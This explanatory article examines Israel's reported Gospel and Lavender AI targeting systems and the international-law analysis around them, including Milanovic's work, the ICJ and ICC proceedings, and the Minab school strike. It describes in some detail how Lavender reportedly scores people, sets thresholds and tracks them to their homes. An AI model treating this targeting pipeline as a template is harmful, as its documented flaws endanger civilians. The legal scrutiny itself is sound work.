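# Marko Milanovic on Israel's Reported Lavender and Gospel Targeting Systems

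## What was reported about Gospel and Lavender, and which rules apply

Marko Milanovic is professor of public international law at the University of Reading and an editor of EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, where scholars and practitioners debate the law of a conflict while it is still going on. His work on mistaken attacks, and on who is responsible for them, is relevant to two Israeli military systems, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. Journalists have described both as AI decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts intelligence and recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

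Israel used Gospel and Lavender in the war that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Most of what the public knows about the two systems comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

### The two investigations

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared on 30 November 2023. Abraham spoke to seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and part of their testimony concerns earlier wars. They said Gospel processes more surveillance data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad members. Each target file included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. A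 general directive set the limit, so that under "Collateral Damage 5" officers could strike any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A person reviewed every target before the attack but, according to one former officer, did not need to spend long on it. Another source, who worked in the division the army created in 2019 to speed up target production, said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced.

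Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, gave the best-known figure for Gospel, 100 targets a day, on the record to the news site Ynet. He was describing the 2021 operation in Gaza, not the later war, and said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year before that. For the later war, the military announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, compared with roughly 5,300 to 6,200 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. The 15,000 figure includes all targets attacked, however officers found them, so it does not show how many Gospel recommended.

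+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) followed on 3 April. Its six anonymous sources were intelligence officers who had served in the current war and worked directly with AI targeting. In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had built a case against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target at home, whatever their rank. The army had never routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them. The software learned the traits of known militants from surveillance data and looked for the same traits in nearly everyone else in Gaza, giving each person a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine that looks for traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones and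 addresses often.

Commanders chose the threshold score above which a person became a target. Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., described that number as a peak. The number changed with the threshold, which B. said officers lowered on days when targets ran short.

After a person was marked, an officer checked that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said this took about 20 seconds per target. Officers then entered the name into tracking software, including a tool called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when the person had entered the family home. They compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the limit in force and chose a bomb, using unguided ones for junior members. The air force then bombed the house. According to the sources, it did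 so on several occasions when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

The reported error rate of 10% comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified a Hamas affiliation correctly in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Multiplying 10% by 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, but that estimate is less reliable than it looks. Lowering a threshold normally raises the share of errors, so a rate measured on one sample may not have held on days when officers were short of targets. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender also said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people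 checking the sample defined "affiliation" as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The sources' own list of typical mistakes includes police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name with a militant, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's.

The sources gave different limits on civilian deaths. One said that officers could kill up to 20 civilians alongside each junior operative in the first weeks, while another said 15. B. recalled a limit of 15 that dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. On several occasions, the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. B. cited the strike of 2 December 2023 on the commander of the Shuja'iya Battalion, and another source put the number at about 300 for the attack on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza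 Brigade.

The officers also disagree on how long this lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior members stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. Another said the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list only after some weeks, once ground troops had entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference affects any estimate of how many strikes began with Lavender.

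### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) publicly promoted Gospel before they had to defend its use. +972 Magazine reported that on 2 November 2023 the IDF Spokesperson described it as a way to use automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official promised minimal harm to non-combatants. A month later, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military was still crediting Gospel with finding enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

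The IDF's tone changed after the Lavender investigation, in a statement to the British press that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It defended unguided bombs as standard equipment in developed militaries, said that Israeli pilots release them at a point calculated by the aircraft's systems, and added that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

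The fullest reply is a web page that the IDF (2024) published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF confirms both tools by name. It says that Gospel, first used operationally in 2021, combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might look into. Lavender organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF adds that its procedures forbid approving strikes by category without assessing each strike.

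Nearly all of this describes what the procedures require. The officers allege that practice departed from such requirements in the first weeks of the war, and a description of the rules cannot show whether it did. The IDF has denied that Lavender is a list of people cleared for attack, but in these two statements it did not mention Where's Daddy? or give the number of people in the database, an error rate, the time analysts spent on each name or any casualty limits. Its denial about prediction also seems inconsistent with a lecture that the head of AI at Unit 8200, "Col. Yoav", gave in early 2023. According to +972 Magazine, the colonel described a tool that learns from known militants, ranks other people by their similarity to them and applies a threshold, but also stressed that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

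The IDF denies that either tool selects targets autonomously, and Human Rights Watch, which examined the tools in September 2024, agrees that they are not autonomous weapon systems. Such systems select and engage targets by processing sensor data, without a person's input. Even on the officers' account, a person approved each strike on a Lavender target. The dispute is over how thorough that approval was, with the IDF describing an independent examination of the intelligence and the officers describing 20 seconds spent listening for a male voice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviews as short as the reported ones likely result from a mix of pressure to approve many targets, fatigue, and automation bias, which is the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

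### What outsiders have been able to confirm

Human Rights Watch worked from official statements, press reports, interviews and some military data that the army had apparently put online by mistake. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but did not confirm any further technical details. It could not document when or where forces used any of the tools, or how far they combined them with other intelligence.

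Human Rights Watch did explain how Lavender probably works. From the 2023 lecture it inferred that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The developers give the algorithm a set of people already suspected of belonging to an armed group (the positives) and a large population whose status nobody has established (the unlabelled). The algorithm looks for features the positives share and then searches the rest for the same features. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so the software has no verified examples of the people it must not pick out. Human Rights Watch concluded that the method relies heavily on guesswork and is not fit for identifying lawful targets. It found that Israel would have violated the laws of war if its forces acted on the recommendations without sufficient scrutiny, as the press had reported, and civilians came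 to harm. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whom a German news site interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), go further and argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that takes its title from the army's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The National (2026) reported that one soldier tells them 20 civilian deaths "became a benchmark", which fits the higher of the two limits from 2024. The directors explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of these testimonies in their investigations, so the film and the articles may share witnesses, and that possibility weakens the corroboration.

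The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* takes the other side, arguing that calculating collateral damage does not show that an army targeted civilians. Armies make the calculation to limit harm, and Abraham's own sources had said that strikes on Lavender targets were still subject to it. This is a fair reading of the testimony, but it leaves open how high the limits were and how reliable the estimates were, which the article itself calls the more consequential dispute.

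The IDF's own statements establish that Gospel and Lavender exist, that analysts use them, and that Gospel dates from 2021 at the latest. It remains disputed whether Lavender scores people at all, whether analysts examined each name independently, and whether commanders weighed each strike on its own. The numbers reported for Lavender (37,000 people, 20 seconds, 10%, and the limits of 15, 20 and over 100) come only from anonymous testimony. That testimony deserves some weight because the officers were describing their own conduct, and because some of those who gave the damaging details also defended the system, including B., who had more trust in it than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

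In the opinion piece *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. Neither total shows how many people died in strikes that began with a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Ben Daniel also retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet exchange about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If the account is accurate, the pressure to bomb did not depend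 on the software, and the army might have found other ways to meet it.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought, regardless of who started them. Its clearest text on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel is not a party to the treaty, but the rules below still bind it as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross found in its 2005 study of customary law that all of these rules apply both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The IDF says its targeting process is subject to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

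The rule of distinction requires that attacks be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 states the rule in general terms. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 52 protects civilian objects from attack. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The IDF's public summary of its procedure repeats the first half of that test almost word for word but omits the second, though the full procedure may well include it.

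The omitted half matters for what the army calls "power targets", the high-rises and public buildings that made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Sources told +972 Magazine that half a floor with some link to Hamas could be enough to put a tower on the list, and that the purpose of bombing these targets was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Such pressure is not a military advantage under Article 52. Classifying people is difficult because Hamas also governed Gaza. Its police officers and civil defence workers are generally civilians, and a score for "affiliation" can fail to distinguish them from its fighters.

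Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances. The treaty sets no minimum time for verification and does not specify how much of the work a machine may do. Twenty seconds might be enough at the end of a long investigation, but the officers complained that no person had carried out such an investigation for junior targets. Article 57 also requires an attacker to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

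Proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, protects civilians near a lawful target. It bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no number or ratio. A court would judge the attack by what the commander knew and expected at the time of the decision, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. The IDF made the same point in its statement to The Guardian. To apply the test to a strike on a house in Gaza, a court would need the target file, with its estimate of civilian deaths, and the limit on such deaths in force that day.

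## What Milanovic has said about the war in Gaza and the two systems

A limited search found no public comment by Milanovic between November 2023 and the end of 2024 on Gospel, Lavender or the +972 Magazine investigations. He wrote and spoke often about the war, so a passing remark in a podcast or on social media may well exist. His known work from those months deals with whether Israel had a right to use force in Gaza at all, the genocide case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the arrest warrants that the International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutor was seeking, and the legality of Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory.

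Other lawyers did discuss the two systems by name, including in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published at the US military academy at West Point on 28 June 2024. The paper accepts +972 Magazine's report that the IDF was using Gospel, but treats the claim that the system contributed to large-scale assassinations in private homes as an allegation.

### The right to use force

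Milanovic published "Does Israel Have the Right to Defend Itself?" on EJIL:Talk! on 14 November 2023, 16 days before the first +972 Magazine investigation, so he could not have been responding to it. The IDF Spokesperson had, however, already described Gospel in public. The post is part of the debate about when states may go to war, and Claus Kreß cites it in that context in *At the Outer Limits of the Right of Self-Defence and Beyond*.

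Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans states from using force against one another. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence, as an exception to this ban, if an armed attack occurs. A state needs the exception only where the ban applies, and the ban does not obviously apply between Israel and Gaza.

If Palestine is a state, the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects its territory, and Israel needs a justification for bombing Gaza. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 allows self-defence against an attack by an armed group. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's separation wall, the ICJ described Article 51 as covering an attack by one state on another, and held that it had no relevance to a threat from inside territory that Israel controlled. If Palestine is not a state, or if the ban does not extend to force inside occupied territory, Israel might need no justification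 under the Charter. But then the limits of self-defence, which permits only the force that is necessary and proportionate to deal with the attack, would not apply either.

Milanovic discussed the same problem with Monika Hakimi of Columbia Law School and Adil Haque of Rutgers Law School in *Hakimi, Haque, and Milanovic on Self-Defense in Gaza* (2023), an episode of JIB/JAB, a podcast on the laws of war. It was released on 20 December, nearly three weeks after the Gospel investigation. The host announced a round table on whether Israel had a right of self-defence after the Hamas attacks, whether the ban on force covers action against armed groups in occupied territory, and whether Article 51 applies if the ban does not. All three questions concern the resort to force. The speakers may have touched on targeting, but it was not the announced subject.

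A view on self-defence does not settle whether a particular strike was lawful, because IHL applies regardless of who had the right to fight. Even if Israel had a full right of self-defence, a strike on a family home would be unlawful if the officers had not done what was feasible to verify that the man they were targeting was a fighter. A strike on a rocket launcher in an empty field could comply with IHL even if Israel had no such right and the war as a whole was illegal.

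"Proportionality" is easy to confuse because it means different things in the law of self-defence and in IHL. In self-defence, lawyers compare the scale of the whole campaign with what is needed to stop or repel the attack. The IHL test applies to one attack at a time. If Milanovic had called Israel's overall response proportionate or disproportionate, we still would not know what he thought of a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member.

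The law on resorting to force and IHL overlap in places. Two days after Milanovic's post, Van Steenberghe (2023), in *A plea for a right of Israel to self-defence*, argued on the same blog for recognising Israel's right in order to restrict its operations, since the law on resorting to force could add limits to those in IHL. On that approach, evidence about how the army selected thousands of targets might help show whether the campaign exceeded what self-defence allowed. The distinction between the two bodies of law also has a political side. According to *Self-Defence in Israel and Palestine*, an essay from Pakistan's Research Society of International Law, opponents of the war often demanded that Israel obey IHL while defending itself. The essay considers even this demand significant, because mainstream Western politicians seemed unwilling to affirm the most basic rules where Palestine was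 concerned.

### The genocide case

On 26 January 2024, in a case brought by South Africa, the ICJ ordered Israel to take measures to prevent acts of genocide in Gaza. Before the judges' separate opinions were available, Milanovic (2024) analysed the order in *ICJ Rules that Israel Takes Measures to Prevent Acts of Genocide*, a post that a Gambian news site republished. The post is a good example of how he handled disputed facts during the war.

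The court's jurisdiction came only from the Genocide Convention, so it did not have to decide whether any particular strike was lawful. Milanovic pointed out that war crimes and crimes against humanity therefore fell outside the case. He thought the physical acts were easy to establish because of the widespread destruction in Gaza, which left intent as the deciding question. The war would be genocide only if the officials directing it meant to destroy the Palestinian people in whole or in part, and not if they acted, for example, with "callous indifference" to the suffering of civilians.

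At this stage the court needed to find only that South Africa's case was plausible. Milanovic read the order as a finding that genocide was plausibly being committed, and added that the final judgment would come years later, under a much higher standard of proof. His reading was open to dispute. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC that the judges had found that the Palestinians' right to protection from genocide was plausible, but had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible.

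The judges relied on statements by Israeli officials that could plausibly be read as showing genocidal intent, but Milanovic noted that they had not analysed these in the detail he would expect in a final judgment. He also pointed out that they had left out Prime Minister Netanyahu's speech invoking Amalek, an enemy the Israelites are commanded to destroy in the Bible. He inferred that the court found the speech more ambiguous than many other people had.

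He was also struck that the court had cited alarmed statements by UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on human rights. He wrote that the rapporteurs, unlike UN fact-finding missions, had "no greater sight of the key facts" than other outside observers. His point was that an expert's title adds little to a factual claim if the expert has only the same public information as everyone else.

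Milanovic did not apply any of this to Lavender, but it is a useful test for the evidence described earlier. By their own account, the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine had the kind of access that the rapporteurs lacked. Their anonymity weakens their testimony, because nobody outside can question them or compare their accounts with the target files. Even eminent commentators do not make the figure of 37,000 more certain by repeating it without a source of their own.

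If officers did approve targets after 20 seconds, that would be evidence that the army cared too little about whether it was killing civilians. It would not be enough to prove that the army intended to destroy a people, but it could still matter a great deal under IHL, where a breach does not depend on genocidal intent.

Milanovic called the order a significant blow to Israel's reputation, partly because the court was almost unanimous. Most of the measures passed by 15 votes to 2. The other two, on incitement and humanitarian assistance, passed by 16 to 1, with the support of Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had appointed for the case. But the court did not order a ceasefire, and Milanovic observed that Israel was already claiming to do most of what the judges had asked. He did not discuss how the army chose its targets.

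### The expert panel at the International Criminal Court

Around that time, Milanovic took on a more formal role. In January 2024 the ICC prosecutor convened the Panel of Experts in International Law (2024) to advise on planned applications for arrest warrants over crimes in Israel and Gaza. Its six members included Theodor Meron, a former president of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the barrister Amal Clooney. Milanovic and Sandesh Sivakumaran, of the University of Cambridge, were its academic advisers. The panel worked without pay and published its report on 20 May 2024, almost seven weeks after the Lavender investigation.

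The prosecutor had asked the panel whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the people named in the applications had committed crimes within the court's jurisdiction. This is the lowest of the ICC's three main standards of proof. Judges need "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The panel reviewed witness statements, expert evidence, and videos and photographs that investigators had authenticated. Most of that material was confidential, so readers of the panel's report cannot check the evidence. The panel gave no advice on admissibility, which includes whether national proceedings should take priority.

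Three of the five suspects were the Hamas leaders Yahya Sinwar, Mohammed Deif and Ismail Haniyeh. The panel found reasonable grounds to believe that they were responsible for war crimes and crimes against humanity in the attacks of 7 October. The charges against them included murder, extermination, hostage-taking, torture and sexual violence.

The other two were Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defence minister. The central charge was that they used the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by besieging Gaza, closing border crossings and severely restricting food, water, electricity, fuel and medicine. The panel found reasonable grounds for this charge and for related crimes, including murder, extermination and persecution. It held that the two men could be responsible for deaths from starvation because they either meant people to die or knew that deaths would follow in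 the ordinary course of events.

The charges also included intentionally directing attacks against civilians. This charge concerned violence connected to the starvation campaign, such as attacks on people gathering to collect food and on humanitarian workers, rather than the air strikes that +972 Magazine had investigated. On the bombing of Gaza in general, the panel recorded only that the prosecutor was still actively investigating alleged crimes. The report does not mention AI, Gospel or Lavender. Since the panel's job was to assess the applications in front of it, this omission is neither criticism nor approval of how the army used the two systems.

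If the prosecutor ever brought charges over those strikes, it would matter that the panel concluded two armed conflicts were taking place in parallel, one between Israel and Hamas and an international one between Israel and Palestine. The panel gave three alternative grounds for the second: that Palestine is a state whose territory Israel attacked without consent, that both are parties to the Geneva Conventions, or that Israel was occupying at least part of Palestinian territory. Under the ICC's statute, launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive is a war crime only in an international conflict, so without the second conflict prosecutors could not charge a commander with that crime for approving such a strike.

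These conclusions can't simply be attributed to Milanovic personally, because the report presents its unanimous views as the panel's and lists him among the people who supported the panel. Lawfare, a US site on national security law, noted that he and Clooney announced the report together on EJIL:Talk! the day it came out. Lawfare also questioned what authority the prosecutor had to appoint outside reviewers. Promoting the report is some evidence that Milanovic generally supported it, but it does not commit him, as an adviser, to every step in the reasoning.

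According to Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, Milanovic is still the prosecutor's Special Adviser on Cyber-Enabled Crimes and is also helping to edit the third edition of the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies in cyberspace. Neither role shows that he has worked on an investigation of Lavender.

The court later issued warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. Marta Bo, a researcher in The Hague, connected the warrants to AI in a post summarised in the Asser Institute's *ICC warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant could be a watershed moment*. Bo wrote that, with Israel reportedly using Gospel and Lavender widely, it was only a matter of time before the ICC scrutinised their use. The applications that the panel reviewed centred on starvation, so they offer little support for the idea that this scrutiny had already begun. The argument is Bo's, and Milanovic's work for the panel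 does not show that he shares it.

### July 2024 and after

Milanovic wrote about the ICJ again on 20 July 2024, the day after the court advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. *The Notion of an Illegal Occupation in the ICJ's Palestine Advisory Opinion* cites his post. The +972 Magazine articles had been public for months, but the opinion gave little reason to discuss them. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion in December 2022, before the war, and the judges said that the request did not cover Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to 7 October.

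The notes to *Owning the Future?* (2025), the 2 May 2025 episode of EJIL: The Podcast!, describe Israel's algorithmic targeting tools as an example of how such technologies amplify civilian harm and how poorly existing law accounts for it. This view could easily be misattributed to Milanovic, because the podcast belongs to the journal he helps edit and he has spoken on other episodes. The speakers on this episode were Dimitri Van Den Meerssche, Angelina Fisher and André Dao. Milanovic did write about AI and targeting in 2026, in a post on the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

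## Wrongly identified targets and who answers for them

On 28 February 2026 a US missile strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Within six weeks Milanovic discussed the strike and the problem of accountability gaps in "AI and the Commission and Facilitation of International Crimes", a post on EJIL:Talk!. An accountability gap exists when someone causes serious harm but the law holds no person or state responsible. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele cites the post for the argument that journalists could identify the building as a civilian school using only open sources. Gbele does not report what Milanovic concluded about accountability gaps, or whether the post mentions Gaza. The argument about open sources also applies to Gospel and Lavender, because the duty to verify depends on what an attacker could feasibly have found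 out.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in session that Saturday morning, with about 260 students present, according to Bo's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties and identified many of the victims by name, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. UN experts put the number at 165 or more. The school was next to a complex of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps but physically separate from it. The Guards' navy had stopped using the building some years earlier, as Rona (2026) noted in *The Iranian School Strike*.

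The New York Times reported that US Central Command had taken its coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the school a military objective. When such data are out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to consult the agency that supplies satellite imagery. Apparently nobody did so thoroughly enough. These details come from press accounts of an internal investigation. Rona wrote in March that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but Airwars found that by June the US had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guards base.

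Gbele uses Milanovic's argument to conclude that better verification was feasible. If reporters could recognise a school from public material, a military with its own satellites presumably could too. The reporters had the advantage of knowing in hindsight which building to examine, while the US reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days. But former military leaders told Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades. If so, the reporters' advantage matters much less, because officers had years to notice the school.

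Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI, which they said the military mostly uses to find unknown or moving targets. The internal investigation reportedly called the strike a human error too. Gbele objects that this label can hide what the software contributed. US officials have confirmed that they used AI in the operation to process intelligence and help analysts identify targets. An operator who makes the final decision may be relying on a classification that a system has already filtered. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) that AI turned the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to check it, though AI did not necessarily create that intelligence.

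That is a plausible account of how AI could make an old error more dangerous. It is weaker as evidence about this strike, because nobody has shown publicly that an AI system handled the school's file. Gbele is careful to say "if" when discussing the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI intelligence platform.

Milanovic's point about open sources applies more easily to Gospel than to Lavender. A school has a playground, pupils and often a website, so an analyst can check a recommendation to bomb it against public imagery. Membership of an armed group leaves no comparable public trace. For Lavender, it makes more sense to ask what the army's own files contained. According to +972 Magazine's sources, officers could adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The army already had that intelligence, so reading at least some of it was probably feasible.

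### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the facts, such as taking a civilian for a fighter. The mistake is honest if the person really held the belief, and reasonable if a careful person with the same information and time would have held it too. An officer who approves a name without opening the file may honestly believe that the man is a fighter, but the belief is hardly reasonable if the file would have shown that he was a paramedic.

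Milanovic was working on the problem of mistaken targeting well before the reports about Lavender. In January 2020, after Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that it said it had mistaken for a missile, Milanovic published a series on EJIL:Talk! about mistakes of fact in the use of lethal force. The following year, Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah submitted a brief to the European Court of Human Rights on Flight MH17, the Malaysian airliner destroyed by a missile over eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to the University of Nottingham's Human Rights Law Centre (HRLC), the brief addressed whether Russia could be held responsible and how the court should treat a mistake of fact under the right to life.

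The court's leading case on such mistakes is *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The court did not fault the soldiers, because they had honestly believed, with good reason, what their superiors told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

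The court reached a similar result in the MH17 case in July 2025. It held Russia responsible for violating the right to life, although it thought that whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so these rulings do not bind them. But the reasoning in *McCann* suggests that a junior officer may have had good reason to trust a Lavender list that superiors had approved, and that the superiors may still have been wrong to approve it.

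IHL is less clear about mistakes. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 57 requires feasible checks. An attacker who skips a feasible check breaches Article 57, even if they honestly believe the target is lawful. If the attacker makes every feasible check and still hits a civilian, many lawyers would find no breach, but others think the attack may still violate the rule of distinction. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* attributes the difficulty to this old uncertainty rather than to AI. It also argues that a state always remains responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon, because a commander must authorise its use in accordance with IHL. The same should hold for Lavender's recommendations, which a person has to approve before anyone acts on them.

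### The dispute over 20-second reviews

The lawyers who have written about the reported 20-second reviews disagree mainly about which part of the process to look at. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that people cannot properly verify targets as fast as the software produces them. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan reply that the system is only a first step, and that separate reviews follow before any attack.

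If Mimran and Dahan have described the practice correctly, spending 20 seconds at one stage need not be a problem, because a commander can reasonably spend little time on a target that two analysts have already investigated. But +972 Magazine's sources deny that those other reviews took place for junior targets. The IDF's account of its procedure supports Mimran and Dahan only on how the process should work.

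Gbele draws on work by Wolf, who divides target verification into stages and observes that errors can enter at several of them, particularly when someone classifies an object as military or civilian. Lavender's errors can enter at this stage, because its score is a classification. The check that B. described came afterwards and established only that the target was a man. It would have caught a woman whom the software had marked, but not a male police officer or civil defence worker, or a man with the same name as a militant. Listening for longer would not have helped much, because a man's voice does not show whether he belongs to Hamas.

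The other check on classification was the manual review of several hundred names. An army can use a sample to estimate how often its software is wrong, but not to find the errors among the remaining names. The review therefore tested the system, while Article 57 requires the army to verify the target.

In Gbele's view, commanders have a duty to verify both the individual target and the reliability of the software, and having a human decision-maker present is not enough to satisfy it. Gbele finds support in a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, written for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. According to the report, commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. This requirement does not depend on the technology used, so it could also apply to an army that relies on Lavender.

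### When a mistaken attack is a war crime

A state can breach IHL without any of its soldiers committing a war crime. Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum treated the two questions separately when they wrote about Minab for Just Security in November 2026. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* covers whether the strike violated IHL, and its sequel, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, covers accountability.

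To convict an individual, prosecutors must also prove a mental state. The ICC's statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and its general rule, in Article 30, requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required mental state, and the article does not state that the mistake must be reasonable. An officer who carelessly but honestly took a civilian for a fighter therefore has a defence at the ICC.

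The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard. Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) explains that it would convict a person who was reckless about whether the targets were civilians. The accused had to have seen the risk and gone ahead, so negligence, even gross negligence, was not enough. The table applies these rules to a strike on someone who turns out to be a civilian.

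| The attacker's state of mind | Guilty at the ICC? | Guilty at the Yugoslavia tribunal? | Did the state breach IHL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the person was a civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk of this and skipped a feasible check | Disputed, probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Honestly took the person for a fighter after careless checks | No | No | Yes |
| Honestly took the person for a fighter after every feasible check | No | No | Disputed, probably not |

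Most of the debate about Minab concerns the two middle rows. Human Rights Watch said in *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) that the reported findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Lawfare argued that failing to update lists of protected sites could breach IHL, and that people who acted recklessly enough might be guilty of a war crime. It also wanted investigators to ask whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had contributed to the attack by dismantling the offices working to reduce civilian harm.

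A UN fact-finding mission went further and concluded that the US had committed war crimes. Rona (2026) says in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case, while Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticised its analysis of the crimes more directly. An ICC trial is unlikely in any case, since neither Iran nor the US has joined the court. The court can, however, try Israelis for crimes committed in Gaza, because Palestine is a member.

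### What a 10% error rate would prove

The following illustration does not come from Milanovic. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were wrongly marked. That does not mean there were 3,700 unlawful strikes, because the army never bombed some of the people Lavender had marked, and later checks may have removed others. A few of those wrongly marked might also have been lawful targets for another reason, such as taking a direct part in the fighting.

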